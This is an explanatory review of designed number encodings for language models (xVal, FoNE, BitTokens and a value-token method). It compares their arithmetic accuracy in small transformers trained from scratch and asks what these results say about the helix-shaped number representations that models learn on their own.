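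## Does building a number encoding into a model improve its arithmetic?

Number vectors in several open models fit a helix, which combines a line for size with circles for remainders. Training produced that shape, so it is hard to tell which parts help a model calculate. Researchers can instead design an encoding by hand, train a model with it and measure the model's arithmetic. If circles make addition exact, a model with circles built into its encoding should add better than one that uses ordinary tokens.

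Zhou and colleagues helped GPT-2-small learn addition by giving it frozen pretrained embeddings. Those embeddings contain both size and periodic patterns, so this result doesn't establish which of the two helped. Two designed encodings come close to separating them, because one supplies only size, as a line, and the other only periodic patterns, as circles.

### A line without circles

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) replaces every number in a text with the same number token and multiplies that token's embedding $u$ by the value, so 37 becomes $37u$ and 38 becomes $38u$. When the model predicts a number token, a second output, trained on squared error, gives the value as a single quantity. Answering 84.7 instead of 85 adds very little to the loss, so training does little to make the model get the last digit exactly right.

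The layers also have trouble distinguishing $37u$ from $38u$, because a model of this kind rescales each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, and these two vectors differ only in length. If the vector also contains a fixed part as long as $u$ and perpendicular to it, 37 and 38 are only 0.04 degrees apart after rescaling, while 0.37 and 0.38 are 0.5 degrees apart. The method therefore works only for values in a narrow range, roughly −5 to 5.

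For wider ranges, Golkar and colleagues offer a variant with several number tokens:

$$\sum_{i=-k}^{k}\tanh(10^{i}x)\,u_i$$

The function tanh levels off at 1, so each token is sensitive to a different order of magnitude. The token with $i=0$ has already leveled off at 37, but the weight of the token with $i=-2$ still rises from 0.354 for 37 to 0.363 for 38.

Golkar and colleagues designed the xVal encoding for scientific data and tested it by training GPT-2-style models from scratch to predict the next temperature at 60 to 90 weather stations. The mean squared error was 0.0043 with xVal and 0.052 with a format that uses three tokens per number. The model trained with that format sometimes predicted 0.1 for values near 1, because it combined the most common group of digits with the most common exponent. The best baseline, which used a separate token for each of 28,800 rounded values, had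 an error of 0.0045. xVal's advantage over this baseline is smaller than the variation between xVal's own runs, but xVal took 9 hours to train instead of 19.

### Circles without a line

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE* (Fourier Number Embedding), give each number a single token too, but write its value as cosines and sines with periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each digit needs two coordinates, and numbers with decimals also get shorter periods. The table shows the codes for 37 and two of its neighbours:

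| Number | xVal | FoNE, period 10 | FoNE, period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | $37u$ | (−0.309, −0.951) | (−0.685, 0.729) |
| 38 | $38u$ | (0.309, −0.951) | (−0.729, 0.685) |
| 47 | $47u$ | (−0.309, −0.951) | (−0.982, 0.187) |

FoNE's entries for 37 are the same as the generalized helix's entries for periods 10 and 100. FoNE leaves out the helix's linear term and its periods 2 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on one kind of problem at a time and compared FoNE with other encodings:

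| Encoding | Six-digit decimal addition | Five-digit subtraction | Three-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Ordinary subword tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

In another of the paper's experiments, FoNE reaches 99.95% accuracy on multiplication, though the abstract reports 100%. For addition, FoNE and digit tokens end with nearly the same accuracy, but FoNE needed 64 times fewer training examples to reach 99%. xVal's failure agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's test of adding along a line in GPT-J.

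The paper also reports that a 26.6-million-parameter model outperformed a fine-tuned Llama-3.2 on addition. In the ICLR 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues make the same claim for a 38-million-parameter model against Llama-3.2-1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, because the two models also differ in size and prior training.

Comparing different periods is more useful for judging the encodings that models learn on their own. Using 2, 5 and 10 as base periods gave almost the same accuracy as using 10 alone, so the extra circles are redundant when the code is exact. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra circles make learned encodings more robust. With a base period of 5 alone, accuracy fell below 5% on every task. This was inevitable because the model must read each digit of its answer from a circle of period 5, where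 2 and 7 share a point.

Zhou and colleagues also tried encoding 567 as the list 5, 6, 7. The best model with this encoding reached 99.3% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after six passes. Rescaling is again the problem, since it makes the encodings of 999999 and 888888 nearly identical.

### Nine requirements for a number token

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, argue that both designs are unsuitable for language models. Their motive is cost. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025, solved 14.2% of their multiplications. With maximal reasoning it solved 97.8%, but used about 8,700 tokens per problem. They set out nine requirements for a better encoding and judged the two designs against them:

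| Requirement | xVal | FoNE |
|---|---|---|
| One token per number | yes | yes |
| Exactly one code per value | yes | yes |
| Code reflects order and distance | yes | yes |
| Covers the desired sizes and precision | no | yes |
| Survives rescaling inside the model | only from −5 to 5 | yes |
| Stays accurate in low-precision arithmetic | no | yes |
| Changes smoothly with the value | yes | yes |
| Readable despite noise | not judged | yes |
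| Lets a network learn arithmetic | no | not multiplication |

FoNE's strength is addition. If each cosine and sine pair is treated as one complex number, the code is $F(x) = \left[e^{2\pi i x/T}\right]_T$, with one entry per period $T$, and

$$F(x+y) = F(x)\odot F(y)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entries that have the same period. A network can therefore find the period-100 entry of a sum from the two period-100 entries alone. This is the rotation of the Clock algorithm, and Kreitner and colleagues point out that it needs no rule for carrying.

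The model still has to handle the carry when it writes its answer. FoNE reads each output digit by comparing a pair of coordinates with ten reference points, one for each digit from 0 to 9. For 37 + 48, rotation puts the period-100 pair at 306 degrees, halfway between the reference points for 8 and 9. To write the 8 in 85, the network must turn the pair back by 18 degrees, an angle that depends on the units digit.

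Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network would have to recover the digits from the circles, do long multiplication with carries, and turn the result back into waves. They offer a proof that every wave of the product depends on many waves of each factor. This is too strong for whole numbers, since the last digit of 37 × 48 depends only on 7 and 8, but it describes the middle digits fairly well. They also tried encoding the logarithm of each number, which makes multiplication a rotation but makes addition hard. They tried to combine the two codes in one model, but failed.

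### Binary digits instead of waves

The proposed BitTokens encoding uses the format in which computers store decimals, with one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the binary digits after the leading 1. In binary, 37 is 100101, or $1.00101 \times 2^5$. The sign bit is 0, the exponent field is 10000000100 (5 plus a fixed offset of 1,023), and the last field is 00101 followed by 47 zeros. Each bit sets one coordinate of the encoding to −1 or 1, and the bits of 1/37 follow to help with division.

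Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters from scratch on ordinary text and six number tasks at once. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from $10^{-14}$ to $10^{15}$. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers:

| Encoding | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
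| One token per digit | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

FoNE's multiplication result fits their argument, but its addition result does not fit the idea that circles make addition easy. Ordinary tokens did better even when the researchers trained each model on addition alone. The score in that test was roughly the share of the 15 significant digits that were right before the first error. FoNE scored 85%, while digit tokens, subword tokens and BitTokens scored almost 100%. The most obvious difference from the tests of Zhou and colleagues is the much wider range of numbers. FoNE needed 49 waves here, and every digit it writes depends on the digits to its right, as the 8 in 85 does.

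The binary code in BitTokens greatly improves multiplication, but only with a suitable training schedule. Kreitner and colleagues started with easy problems, such as those with few non-zero digits, and moved on to harder ones. Without this schedule, BitTokens fell from 99% to 39% on the same measure, below the 48% for digit tokens. With the schedule but with decimal digits in place of bits, the result was 53%.

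Encoding a number as a single token can also hurt performance. When averaging a list of numbers, models using digit or subword tokens scored about 97%, while models using BitTokens scored 53%. Kreitner and colleagues think this is because a model that writes its answer in several tokens can calculate a little more at each one.

### Adding the value to ordinary digits

Dutulescu and colleagues keep the ordinary tokens and place an extra token in front of each number. For 37, the model reads this token, then "3" and "7". A small network computes the extra token's embedding from the number's decimal digits, sign, digit count and number of decimal places. The model therefore has information about the whole number before it reads the first digit.

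When the model writes an answer, the value isn't known in advance, so the model uses its own internal vector to estimate the missing embedding. Training pushes this estimate towards the embedding of the right answer. This encourages the model to compute the whole result before it writes the leading digit, where carries cause errors in left-to-right addition. The method doubles the compute needed for training because each example needs two passes through the model.

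The experiment used models with the GPT-2 architecture, trained from scratch on about 21.9 million problems with numbers of up to seven digits. The problems came from the benchmark in *Number Cookbook* and included integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The baseline, which read one digit per token, answered 68.7% of the test problems exactly. The two versions of the new method, which differ in the small network, reached 72.0% and 72.4%.

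| Task | Digit tokens | With value token (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 66.0% | 68.2%, 68.2% |
| Subtraction | 77.2% | 78.8%, 78.8% |
| Multiplication | 24.5% | 34.0%, 36.7% |
| Exact division | 46.4% | 63.5%, 64.6% |
| Remainders | 7.6% | 5.9%, 5.1% |

The gains are small for addition and larger for multiplication and exact division. An older method, in which the model first writes how many digits the answer has, did better on multiplication (54.5%) but worse on average (63.3%). Dutulescu and colleagues attribute their gains to an explicit sense of magnitude. But the extra token also contains every digit of the number, so the gains may come from having all the digits in one place. Removing the digits from the token and keeping only the size would test this.

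### What the designed encodings say about the learned ones

These experiments support the earlier findings that a line alone is too imprecise for exact arithmetic and that circles with periods that are powers of ten are enough for exact addition of six-digit numbers. The experiments also show that the input doesn't need circles, because small models learned to add almost perfectly from digit tokens and from bits. OLMo 2 32B likewise adds accurately, although its embeddings show little wave-like pattern.

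Accuracy doesn't show how a model calculates. A network that receives FoNE codes could convert them into digits in its first layer and never calculate by rotation. The success of bit encodings also isn't evidence against wave representations in pretrained models, because those models learn from text in which almost all numbers are decimal.

A good encoding also doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) tested six published ways of biasing models towards correct addition. Many of them let models handle longer sums, some much longer, but accuracy still collapsed beyond a certain length.

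All four encodings were tested in models trained from scratch, and the largest model whose size is known has 117 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues and Dutulescu and colleagues both leave large pretrained models to future work. Replacing the number embeddings in a pretrained model is harder because its later layers have adapted to the old ones, and the embedding for 1984, for example, may hold associations with the year that can't be derived from its value. Grouping digits from the right, however, improved arithmetic in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without retraining.

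The closest evidence from a pretrained model comes from Kadlčík and colleagues, who repaired four number embeddings in Llama 3 1B. Their results suggest that more regular waves help somewhat, but most of the errors remained after the repair.
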